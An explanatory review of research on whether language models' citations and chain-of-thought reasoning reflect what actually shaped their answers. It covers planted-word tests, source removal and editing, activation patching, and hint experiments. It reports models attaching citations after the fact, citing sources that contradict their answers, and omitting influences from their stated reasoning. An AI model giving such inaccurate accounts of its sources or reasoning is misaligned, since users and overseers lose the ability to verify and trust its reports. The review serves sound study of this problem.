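3. The model answers the question again, with the doctored passage in its input. If it cites that passage for the same words, the researchers count this as post-rationalization.

Command R+ gave the same answer about *Rocky*, kept its two original citations and added the Nixon passage as a third.

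| Where the researchers planted the words | Cases | Same words in the new answer | Planted passage cited for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random passage retrieved for another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The paper's abstract misleadingly presents the highest figure as "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". That figure is the share of doctored passages that the model cited in an experiment designed to make it cite them, and the passages behind ordinary answers don't have words planted in them. The percentages also leave out cases where the original words didn't reappear. As shares of all cases, they would be 9%, 39% and 35%.

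Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the doctored passages might have informed the answers. When they gave the model only the doctored passage, it produced the original words in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when it had passages it had originally cited. They had expected almost none from the doctored passages. The model may have answered from memory, or it may have used the planted name as a hint. If it used the hint, the passage influenced the answer, and the citation was not just added afterward.

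### Adding a control

The model might have cited a doctored passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) controlled for this when they repeated the test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They mainly used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and told it to end each sentence with exactly one citation.

When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article about him. The researchers then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, even though the passage about Ledger was still in its input.

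To find how many such citations the planted words caused, Khan and Bhuyan subtract the citations that would have occurred anyway:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

On one set of questions, the model cited a random passage containing planted words in 37 of 433 cases (8.5%). It cited the same passage without those words in 4 cases (0.9%), so 7.6 percentage points of the citation rate are attributable to the planted words.

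The researchers could work out some control rates without running the model. In the main version of the test, they planted words in a retrieved passage that the model didn't cite for the claim. Removing those words restores the original input exactly. The model always chose its most probable next word, so it would then repeat its original answer. That answer didn't cite the passage for the claim, so the control rate is 0%.

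If a passage was already cited for another sentence and the researchers count a citation anywhere in the answer, the control rate is 100%, because they picked the passage from those the answer cited without planted words. On Natural Questions, the model cited such passages in 58 of 69 cases (84%) after planting. That is 16 points below the control rate, so it isn't evidence of post-rationalization. When the researchers counted only citations for the claim whose words they had copied, the control rate was 0% and the attributable rate was 13%. Wallat and colleagues also counted only citations for the copied words, so their 55% isn't explained by counting citations for other sentences.

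For random passages, the researchers had to measure the control. Models cited them without planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases, or 0.2%.

### Does training for correct answers help?

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning. The training rewards each agent when its final answer matches a known correct one. It also rewards one of them, R-Search, for steps in its search, but it doesn't reward any of the three for citing the right passage.

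| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B before this training | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

These are attributable rates from the main version of the test. The first three sets use Wikipedia passages, while RAGTruth uses other web text and its questions get longer answers. The researchers can't tell which difference explains RAGTruth's low rates.

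Even the highest rate in the table is far below Command R+'s 57%. One likely reason is that Command R+ cited about three documents per statement, so it could add the doctored passage to its existing citations, whereas Qwen had to drop its original citation to cite the passage. The studies also used different models, and Khan and Bhuyan kept the cases where the planted words didn't reappear.

Reinforcement learning made little difference. The only statistically significant change was a worsening of 3.0 points for R-Search on RAGTruth. But on Natural Questions and HAGRID, the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, which is half the original rate, so training could have reduced the problem there by a quarter without the researchers noticing. The estimates for RAGTruth are more precise, and their confidence intervals include improvements of at most 0.7 points.

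The agents were also trained to search repeatedly, but here they received five fixed passages and couldn't look for more. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the original model. The results therefore don't show how well these agents cite when they can search. Khan and Bhuyan suggest building the planting test into the reward, which would be one way to train directly for faithful citation.

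### What does a moved citation show?

A citation that moves to a doctored passage shows that the model is sensitive to matching words, but it doesn't show that the answer came from memory. In the Ledger case, the model may have taken the name from the passage about Ledger both times, then chosen a citation by looking for similar wording. If so, the answer came from a document and only the citation was wrong.

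Citing the cartoon may also have made sense. Its plot summary mentions the Joker and, once the text was planted, includes the words "Heath Ledger plays the". The prompt restricted the model to the passages, and one of them now seemed to contain the answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility and say they haven't checked by hand how often it applies.

The Nixon passage is a cleaner test because nothing else in it relates to *Rocky*. In both studies, models cited random passages like this one less often than relevant ones, so they seem to respond partly to a passage's subject and not just to matching words.

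A citation that stays put also doesn't show that the model used the source. A model could recall Ledger's name from training, look for the passage that best supports it and correctly choose the one about him every time. It would pass the planting test even though every citation was post-rationalized. The rate at which citations move is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for how often the model post-rationalizes. Activation patching, which copies a model's internal activations from one run into another, is one way to separate the choice of answer from the choice of citation. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) applies this method to citations.

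### Removing the source

Another approach is to change the cited source and see whether the answer changes. The simplest version removes one document at a time. If the answer stays the same without the cited document, the model didn't need that document but may still have used it, because another document may contain the same fact. If two pages both date the Tarnwick footbridge to May 1932, removing either one may not change the answer, so both will look unused.

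Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce this problem by removing many random combinations of sources. Their method estimates how much each source, usually a single sentence, contributed to a statement:

1. Remove a random subset of the sources and calculate the probability that the model would write its original statement from what remains.
2. Repeat this with other subsets.
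3. Convert each probability *p* to its logit, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.
4. Find the weights that best predict the logits from which sources were present: logit ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …, where *v* is 1 for a source that was present and 0 for one that was missing.

The weight *w* is the source's score. The fitting procedure, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sources matter. In one example, this let the researchers score 98 sentences with 32 random removals.

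Suppose a model writes that the Tarnwick footbridge opened in May 1932, and its input contains a town history (A), a newspaper report (B) and a page about paint (C). These invented numbers show how the scores work:

| Sources present | Probability of writing "May 1932" | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 98.8% | 4.4 |
| A and B | 98.8% | 4.4 |
| A and C | 90.0% | 2.2 |
| B and C | 50.0% | 0.0 |
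| C only | 10.0% | −2.2 |

The weights that fit are 4.4 for A, 2.2 for B and 0 for C, with *b* = −2.2. LASSO would shrink them slightly. Removing B lowers the probability by 9 points when A is present and by 40 points when A is missing. On the logit scale, the drop is 2.2 in both cases, so a single number can describe B's contribution. If the answer cites only the paint page, the citation is unfaithful. If the model knew the date from training, the probability would be high in every row and all three weights would be close to zero.

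These scores measure how much a source contributed to an answer, not whether it supports the answer, so a source can score highly even if it contradicts the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that if a model misreads a fact and writes something false, a search for supporting text may find nothing, but their method should identify the fact that the model misread.

### How often does removing a source change the answer?

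In a small experiment, removing the cited evidence did far more damage than removing other evidence. Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, tested an agent that explores a knowledge graph, a network of linked people, places and other entities. The agent typically visited about twelve entities per question and cited two.

| What the researchers removed | Questions answered correctly |
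|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 of 25 |
| Everything the agent had cited | 9 of 25 |
| The same amount of uncited material, chosen at random | 21 of 25 |
| Everything it had visited but not cited | 17 of 25 |
| Everything except what it had cited | 17 of 25 |

The comparison with random removal matters because almost any change can affect an agent's answer. Random removals changed 31% of answers, while removing the cited entities changed 76%, so the answers clearly depended at least partly on the cited entities. The last two rows suggest uncited material also helped, but each represents a loss of only two questions.

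Terrenzi and colleagues left out five questions that the model could answer without any documents, because they wanted to study how it used the graph. The model would also be most likely to answer those questions from memory and attach a citation afterward. The result therefore shows that citations matter when a model needs its sources, but it doesn't measure how often a model cites sources it doesn't need.

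Uncited documents can also look influential when they only change the wording. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a question about whether the filmmakers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Removing one of the sources the model cited had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the output noticeably. But the paper's score counts changes in wording and citations as well as changes in the answer, and the example is a single question put to a small model.

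### Editing the source

Editing a fact gives a clearer result than removing it, because the model has to choose between two answers. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took numbers, mostly dates, that appeared in both a model's answer and its passages. They replaced each number with a false value throughout the passages and asked the question again. They classified the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the new value, and from memory if it repeated the old one, which was no longer in any passage.

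When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple released it on 29 June 1967, so it had clearly used them. But when the passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model wrote that the empire began in 1037 and still cited two of the passages.

| Model | Claims from memory | Claims from memory that had a citation | Claims from the passages that had a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
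| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The models usually followed the passages. When they answered from memory instead, the four larger models still cited sources about as often as usual, even though those sources contradicted the answer. The smallest model's figures for answers from memory come from only six claims, so they mean little.

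The results depended heavily on how the passages were edited. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage called "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the original year. Correcting this lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate was 4.6% when dates were moved by two to five years and 16.3% when they were moved by 120 to 200 years. Some of the cases with larger edits reflect good judgment, since a model that uses a passage may still reject an impossible date, so the smaller edits are a better guide to whether the model uses its source.

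Some cases don't fit either category. When the researchers changed the date of the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, Qwen2.5-14B gave that year but added that the source might contain an error. It added a warning like this in about a quarter of its cases. The researchers count these as answers from the passages, which is fair, since the model still gave the answer in the passage.

This test shows whether the model follows its memory or the passages when they conflict, but even a clear result doesn't show where the original answer came from. Qwen2.5-7B could give the correct value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the false passage for 191 of them. It may still have relied on memory for its original answers, when the passages didn't conflict with what it remembered.

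Removal and editing tests can therefore disagree about the same claim. Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B's claims to see whether its scores could distinguish claims drawn from memory from claims drawn from the passages. ContextCite scored 0.507, about the same as guessing (0.5). They suggest that removing a passage measures how much it adds to the model's confidence, not where the claim came from. The best methods they tried compare the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages. These methods averaged 0.79, but they mostly detect whether the model already knew the fact, not whether it relied on that knowledge.

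Abbas and colleagues go too far in their conclusion about ordinary citation checkers. NLI models did no better than chance at identifying claims that the language models made from memory. The researchers attribute this to the language models choosing passages that agree with what they remember. But the passages in this experiment didn't agree, because the researchers had removed the remembered date from all of them. A good checker should have noticed the conflicting dates. The argument does apply to unedited passages, which can agree with a remembered claim.

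Failing to cite a source that affected the answer may be a more common problem in agents that work through long tasks. Cai and Cai (2026), in *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, also swapped values to compare the passages that agents cited with those that affected their answers. Only 1.5% of citations had no effect on the answer, but the agents failed to cite 20.7% of the passages that did. A reader who checks every link in such an answer could still miss some of the evidence behind it.

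### Can models report what they used?

Asking a model what it relied on would be simpler, but most models answer this question badly. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models questions along with a user's suggested answer. Each model had to end its response by naming any information it had relied on. They then removed the suggestion and asked each question four more times. When a model had agreed with the suggestion, they counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave that answer at most once without it, and as having no influence if the model gave it at least three times.

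Nine of the models credited only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that influenced their answers. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of them, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 distinguished the two better, crediting 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of the others. Zhou and colleagues score the models on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of influential suggestions a model credits and the share of other suggestions it leaves out. Guessing scores 0.50, and the eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

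These scores don't measure how often models cite sources unfaithfully, because the tests used suggestions from users rather than retrieved documents, and a model may be more likely to credit a web page than to report that it followed a user's suggestion. But the scores come from much stronger models than the planting and editing tests used, and those models still rarely distinguished an answer they had adopted from one they would have given anyway.

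## What do a model's internal activations show about how it cites?

Editing a passage can show whether an answer depends on it, but not how the model decides to add a citation. Researchers who have a model's weights can study that decision by examining its internal activations. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Ian van Dort and Maria Heuss of the University of Amsterdam did this for a small model and found that its decision depended heavily on whether the name in the question also appeared in the document.

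### How activation patching works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for each one. In every layer, attention heads update these activations with information from earlier tokens, and then a component called an MLP updates each token's activations separately.

Activation patching tests whether a particular activation matters by copying it from one run of the model into another. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), which applies the method to models that process images, describes these steps:

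1. Choose two inputs, called clean and corrupted, that differ in a key fact and lead to different outputs.
2. Run the model on the clean input and save the activation of one component, such as an attention head.
3. Run the model on the corrupted input, but replace that component's activation with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output moves toward the clean output.

A change in the output after patching an activation is stronger evidence than a probe can give. A probe may detect information that the model never uses, but a patch changes the output only if later parts of the model respond to it.

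### Three stages in one small model

Van Dort and Heuss patched activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In their example, the model receives the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and has to name Uganda's capital. The prompt tells it to cite the document as "[1]" if relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. For the corrupted run, they replaced the document with a sentence of the same structure about something else.

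Once the model has written "Kampala", it can open a bracket for a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers took the model's raw score, or logit, for the bracket and subtracted its logit for the full stop. They then calculated how much of the gap between the two runs a patch closed:

score = (patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)

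Suppose the difference is 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the irrelevant one, and copying one head's activation raises it from −4 to −2. The score is (−2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.25, so that head restores a quarter of the preference for citing. The researchers also patched activations from the corrupted run into the clean one to find the components that are necessary for citing.

The process starts in the first layer, where an MLP changes the activations for "Uganda" in the document. This information then reaches the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both runs, yet patching the activations for that one word was enough to restore or remove the citation. These activations seem to mark the name as one the document has already mentioned.

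In layers 10 to 20, many heads and MLPs each slightly increase the model's preference for citing. Corrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of that preference, but restoring any single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Van Dort and Heuss compare this to a series of checks that must all succeed, which would make a citation easy to prevent but hard to produce.

Finally, the signals combine at the last token of the answer, where later components raise the bracket's score relative to the full stop's. This measure can't show whether the components promote the citation or just make the model less likely to end the sentence.

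### Can researchers control the citations?

If these components control citing, making them stronger or weaker should change how often the model cites. Van Dort and Heuss multiplied the components' outputs by a constant and tested the model on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. When the model had failed to cite a relevant document, multiplying by 1.2 produced more than 90% of the missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. When it had cited an irrelevant document, multiplying by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations and made the answers slightly less accurate. With only 13 cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

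This is good evidence that the components affect how much the model cites in general, but not that they distinguish good citations from bad ones. Across all of PopQA, strengthening them produced more correct citations and slightly more spurious ones, while weakening them reduced both.

The gains were small on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents. The researchers counted an answer's citations as correct only if they included every necessary document and no others. The share of answers with correct citations rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. At a slightly higher setting, the number of answers that were both right and correctly cited rose from 4 to 124 out of 6,808, or 1.8%. The scoring missed some citations in other formats, such as "from Document 1", so these figures may be somewhat low.

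### Does citing run separately from answering?

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a model can generate a citation through a separate process that runs in parallel with the one that produces the answer. If so, a model could take its answer from memory and cite a document only because it mentions the right name. They had expected that in a faithful system the activations for the answer would be central to the decision to cite. Those activations had an effect but weren't among the most decisive.

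The evidence for two separate processes is weaker than the evidence for name matching. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't map the components that produce the answer, so they can't say how much these overlap with the components that produce the citation. Some overlap is likely, because a model that takes "Kampala" from the document also has to find the sentence about Uganda. Patching also detects only what differs between two runs. If the model knows the capital and writes "Kampala" both times, much of the computation behind the answer may be the same in both runs, and patching would miss it.

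Two of their own results also suggest a connection between citing and answering. They describe a correct answer token as necessary but not sufficient for a citation. On HotpotQA, strengthening the citation components raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, which would be surprising if those components had nothing to do with answering.

The experiment also leaves out the case that matters most here, a document about the right subject that contradicts the answer. The irrelevant documents changed the subject and the fact together, so the results can't show whether the model checks anything beyond the name. Two more kinds of document would help. Suppose the model answers "Kampala" every time:

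| Document | Cited by a model that only matches names? | Cited by a model that checks the fact? | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kampala is the capital of Uganda | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sentence about another country | No | No | Yes |
| Uganda exports coffee | Yes | No | No |
| Jinja is the capital of Uganda | Yes | No | No |

Name matching would therefore explain why a model cites sources that don't address its answer, as well as sources that contradict it. It also fits Abbas and colleagues' editing experiment, where the Seljuk Empire answer cited passages that contradicted it. But that experiment used a different model, and nobody patched that model's activations.

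The same components may not do the same job when the document contradicts the answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work on attention heads that favour either the document or the model's memory. Some of these heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed only slightly.

Training experiments give some independent support for the idea that citing and answering can be separate behaviors. In *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, Pandya (2026) trained six models to answer in English and Hindi with citations. After the third stage of training, Llama-3.2-1B included citations in 94.2% of its Hindi answers and in none of its English ones. These figures measure how often the model added citations, not whether it used the documents.

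A direct test would compare the components a model uses to produce an answer with those it uses to cite sources for it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) makes a similar comparison between a model's decisions and its reports about them, across 100 characters that the model portrayed. The reports were slightly more faithful for characters where deciding and reporting relied on more of the same weights. The correlation was only 0.197, and its confidence interval (0.006 to 0.375) barely excludes zero.

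### Tracing an answer back to its sources

Researchers can also use a model's internal activations, rather than its citations, to find out which documents influenced its answer. One approach is to measure how much attention each passage receives, but *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that attention-based methods have been accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others.

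*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method called MIRAGE. It first selects the answer tokens whose predictions change most when the documents are removed. For each of these, it calculates how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in every document token. MIRAGE then cites the documents with the most influential tokens.

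To compare MIRAGE with a model's own citations, Qi and colleagues had two 7B models write cited answers, then replaced the citations with ones generated by MIRAGE. They scored both versions with TRUE, the NLI model used in ALCE. The F1 score rose from 30.6 to 45.6 for Zephyr, but only from 26.0 to 27.6 for Llama 2, whose precision fell. The models had left more than half of their sentences without a citation, and much of the improvement came from adding citations to these.

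The two methods gave different results for an answer on library alarms. Zephyr wrote that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms, and cited a document about home security. The document doesn't support that claim, because it says that entering the code stops a siren that is already sounding. MIRAGE traced the sentence to no document, which Qi and colleagues treat as correct. But the document contains the phrase "entering your code into your keypad", which is very close to Zephyr's wording. Zephyr probably used the document and misstated what it says. If so, MIRAGE failed to detect the document's influence.

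MIRAGE can also cite a document that made the answer's words more likely but doesn't support its claim. When an answer mentioned "Science ABC", for example, MIRAGE cited two documents that contained the name, although neither supported the sentence.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, use a simpler procedure that removes one sentence of the documents at a time. They keep the original answer fixed and compare the model's predictions for each of its tokens with and without that sentence. Their measure of the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For sentence *c*, the score is the sum over all tokens *r* in the answer:

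score(*c*) = Σ JSD(predictions for *r* with every sentence, predictions for *r* without *c*)

One question was about the birth date of the person who was in the Swedish pop group Ratata. The sentence with Mauro Scocco's birth date scored 18.64, while the sentence naming him as the group's singer scored 0.11, even though a reader would need both facts to check the answer. Another sentence also linked Scocco to Ratata, so removing either of the two sentences that made this link changed little. ContextCite was designed to reduce this problem.

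Li and colleagues report that their method identified the right sentence about 10.7% more accurately than earlier methods, including ContextCite and MIRAGE. When they applied the same measure to individual components, they found that the most relevant attention heads were mostly in the higher layers. Masking the top ten heads changed the output more than masking ten random ones (2.23 compared with 1.53), but the difference isn't large, given that the results for random heads varied by 0.76.

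One of their experiments comes closer to the missing case because it counts answers that contradict the truth even though the relevant sentence contained it. Weakening five of the top components when they pushed against the answer reduced the rate of these errors in Qwen2-7B from 13.4% to 8.2%, while weakening random components reduced it only to 12.7%. This suggests that internal components contribute to the errors, but the size of the effect is uncertain because none of these percentages corresponds to a whole number of the 200 questions the researchers describe.

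Neither study's main results show how often the traced sources match the model's own citations. Qi and colleagues compared both sets of citations with TRUE's verdicts instead of with each other. Li and colleagues used prompts that didn't ask for citations, and checked their results against sentences that the benchmarks mark as evidence. Both studies therefore judge a method for tracing what influenced an answer partly by whether it finds supporting text, so a method could score lower for correctly tracing an error to a sentence the model misread.

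### Do bad citations leave a trace?

In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) looked for internal signals that separate supported citations from unsupported ones. Two Llama models wrote reports from up to 15 documents, and a larger Llama model judged 873 of their citations. The researchers then measured internal activity as each model wrote a citation number, including how strongly the MLPs changed the activations. Many researchers think models store facts mainly in their MLPs.

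The MLPs made larger changes when the citation was correct. This counts against the simple theory that citations fail because the model's memory overrides the documents, although the size of a change doesn't show what information it carried. Dassen and colleagues also conclude that the signs of a correct citation change with model size. One signal, the agreement between attention and the MLPs, pointed the opposite way from the 3B model in their best detector for the 8B model, but the same way in their other two 8B detectors.

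The best detector scored 0.737, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It caught 69% of the 8B model's unsupported citations, but two-thirds of its warnings were false. The paper's headline improvement of up to 37.5% is relative to a competing method that scored 0.536. A simpler method, which measured how uncertain the model was about its words, scored 0.67.

The paper illustrates the problem with an example in which a model correctly gives a dose of 100 mg but cites a document that gives 10 mg. Dassen and colleagues interpret the internal signals as evidence that the dose came from memory. But a different document in the input also gave 100 mg, so the model may have read the dose there and cited the wrong document. Their detectors don't distinguish sources that contradict the answer from sources that don't mention it, so the scores don't show whether contradictions produce a distinct internal signal.

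Most of this work involves models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Li and colleagues also traced answers to sentences with Qwen3-Next-80B, and their method again balanced accuracy and compute better than competing methods. But they mapped heads and MLPs only in the smaller models. Outside researchers can't patch a commercial assistant unless its developer gives them access to its activations.

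## Does a contradicting citation reveal a gap between how an answer was made and how it is justified?

When a cited page contradicts an assistant's claim, the assistant seems to have reached its answer one way and justified it another. For example, an assistant might write that the Tarnwick footbridge opened in May 1932 and cite a page that gives May 1934. If it had relied on that page and read it correctly, it wouldn't have written 1932. The date must have come from something other than the page's contents, so the citation misrepresents where the answer came from.

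This argument assumes that the page really contradicts the claim, that the model received the contradicting line, and that a page can shape an answer only if the model reads it correctly. Any of these assumptions can be false.

### What else could explain the mismatch?

The checker may be wrong. HallOumi rejected many health statements that people considered supported, and a checker can also report a conflict where there is none. Checkers also miss real conflicts. In the editing experiment by Abbas and colleagues, the passages contradicted the claims Qwen2.5-7B made from memory, but an NLI model gave those claims a higher average support score (0.329) than the claims Qwen2.5-7B made from the passages (0.214).

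The model may never have received the contradicting line. The search may have supplied only a snippet, or the page may have changed later, as with the Overviews about the weather.

The system may have cited the wrong document for a fact. If another document in the input gave May 1932, the answer had a source and only the citation is wrong. The gap between the answer and its justification is then a clerical error.

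Finally, the model may have misread the page. It might have found "May 1932" in a sentence about the start of construction and taken it for the opening date. In that case the citation correctly identifies where the answer came from, even though the page doesn't support the answer.

The editing experiment allows a rough comparison of two of these explanations with memory. By the published figures, Qwen2.5-7B made about 48 claims that cited a passage without the claimed number in it. The model had answered from memory in 35 of them, and in the other 13 or so it had taken the number from one passage and cited another. This suggests that memory is the main cause, but the experiment was designed to make the passages conflict with the model's memory, which rarely happens in ordinary searches.

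Abbas and colleagues also left out most misreadings, because they discarded the 19% to 24% of cases in which the answer contained neither the original number nor the false one. In every model, these cases outnumbered the answers from memory. Some of the discarded answers may have just omitted the date, but this group would also include answers from a model that misread its passage.

### What can a reader infer from a citation?

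A reader who follows a link learns whether the source supports the claim, but a gap depends on whether the model used the source. This table combines the two for 1,000 cited claims, using invented numbers and leaving out sources that don't address the claim.

| | The model used the source | The model didn't use the source |
|---|---|---|
| **The source supports the claim** | It read "May 1932" and wrote that (882 claims) | It remembered May 1932 and cited a page that agrees (80 claims) |
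| **The source contradicts the claim** | It misread a page that gives May 1934 (18 claims) | It remembered May 1932 and cited a page that gives May 1934 (20 claims) |

The model didn't use the source for 100 of the 1,000 claims (10%), but it didn't use the source for 20 of the 38 contradicted claims (53%). A contradiction is therefore evidence of a gap, though in this example it makes a gap only slightly more likely than not. The more often a model misreads its sources, the weaker this evidence becomes.

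A supporting source barely lowers the chance of a gap, from 10% to 8% (80 of 962), and four out of five gaps occur in answers whose citations support them. This part of the example is probably realistic, because models recall many common facts correctly and can easily find a page that agrees.

The word "unfaithful" can hide whether a model misread its source or ignored it. The standard definition, from Wallat and colleagues, requires a faithful citation to be both correct and causal, so a citation to a misread source is unfaithful even if that source alone shaped the answer. Van Dort and Heuss build on this definition in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, but their own wording requires only that the model genuinely used the document. Taken literally, that would make a citation to a misread page faithful. A study that calls contradicted citations unfaithful may be correct by definition without having shown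 that the model ignored its sources.

### Is a citation an explanation or a pointer?

Whether it matters that a model didn't use a source it cites depends on what the citation is for. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of attribution. In both, a source counts as an attribution for a piece of output if its score reaches a chosen threshold. For corroborative attribution, the score measures whether the source supports the output. For contributive attribution, which they discuss mainly for training data, it measures how much the source influenced the output, so a source can qualify as one kind without qualifying as the other.

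On one view, a citation explains where the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues treat citations that a model writes along with its answer as self-explanation, and point out that one dictionary defines "attribute" as explaining something by indicating a cause. Khan and Bhuyan call the citation marker "a promise about provenance". This view is strongest when someone wants to fix a system or decide how far to trust it. Worledge and colleagues argue that finding a page that confirms an answer does little to explain why the model gave it. If a medical assistant's citations always agree with what it learned in training, a hospital that updates the assistant's documents can't assume that the answers will change too.

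On the other view, a citation tells the reader where to check the claim. A historian who has known for years when a bridge opened may look up a book to cite for the date. Nobody would call that dishonest, provided the historian checked that the book gives the date.

Human citations often work this way. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, asked 9,380 researchers in 15 fields about 17,154 randomly chosen citations from their own papers. Respondents said that 54% of the cited works had influenced them little or not at all. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a 2003 analysis that tracked how misprints spread between reference lists and estimated that authors copy 70% to 90% of citations without reading the original. That estimate may be too high, because someone who copies a misprinted reference may still have read the paper.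 Even if researchers often cite carelessly, that is a poor excuse for an assistant to do the same.

The two views demand different things of an assistant:

| | Citation as explanation | Citation as pointer |
|---|---|---|
| Which sources should it cite? | Those that shaped the claim | Those that support the claim |
| What if it answered from memory? | Leave out the citation, or name its own memory as the source | Find a source that supports the claim |
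| May it add sources after writing? | No, because they had no part in the answer | Yes, if it checks them |
| What if it misread the source? | The citation shows where the error came from, but the claim is still wrong | The citation fails |

Wallat and colleagues say that a faithful model answering from memory should "either cite itself or just omit a citation". Naming the training documents behind a remembered fact would be more informative but is much harder. In *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, Silvello (2026) says this would require a list of the training items that shaped the output, each weighted by its contribution. Silvello considers it realistic only for open models whose developers have documented the training data.

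The pointer view has its own weakness. An assistant that looks for a source after deciding on an answer may pass over three pages that give 1934 and cite the one that gives 1932. The citation would be correct, but it would mislead the reader about what the search found overall. To avoid this, the assistant has to report serious disagreement between sources.

Abbas and colleagues go further and argue that a passage that agrees with a claim doesn't confirm it unless the model drew the claim from that passage. That is too strong, because a reliable record of the bridge's opening is good evidence for the date whether or not the model read it, just as the historian's book is. But if the model didn't read the record, the reader has no assurance that the model would have changed its answer if the record had given a different date.

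Silvello adds a third purpose, to credit the people who created or curated the information. A pointer can help the reader without giving that credit, for example if an assistant takes a fact from one database and cites a better-known page that repeats it.

Most readers only need a citation to point to a source that supports the answer, which is also what Google promises when it describes the links in AI Overviews as supporting the information. A contradicting citation breaks that promise regardless of how the model produced the answer. Readers can establish this by comparing the answer with the source, but showing that the citation falsely explains how the model produced the answer takes an experiment.

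Developers' instructions can also settle which view applies. Van Dort and Heuss told their model never to cite information it didn't get from the document, so a citation in their experiment was explicitly a statement about where the answer came from. Khan and Bhuyan's model had to cite a passage in every sentence, so it had no way to indicate that an answer came from memory.

### Do models explain their reasoning any better?

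If citations are explanations, they should have the same problems as other explanations that models give. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. They biased models toward a particular answer, for example by showing them sample questions whose correct option was always the same letter. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the models' answers shifted significantly, but their reasoning didn't mention the bias.

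Later models trained to reason at length have the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in questions and looked at cases where the hints changed the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention the hint, with disclosure rates as low as 25%. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found models justifying biased answers without mentioning the bias even on ordinary questions with no artificial hints, although reasoning models did this less than others.

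When a model's reasoning leaves out a hint that changed its answer, that doesn't prove the rest of the reasoning is false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that much of this reasoning is incomplete, since a short text can't describe everything that affects an answer. They tested three small models with hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning failed to mention it at least 80% of the time. But in many of their tests, replacing this reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one test in 60%, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it left out the hint.

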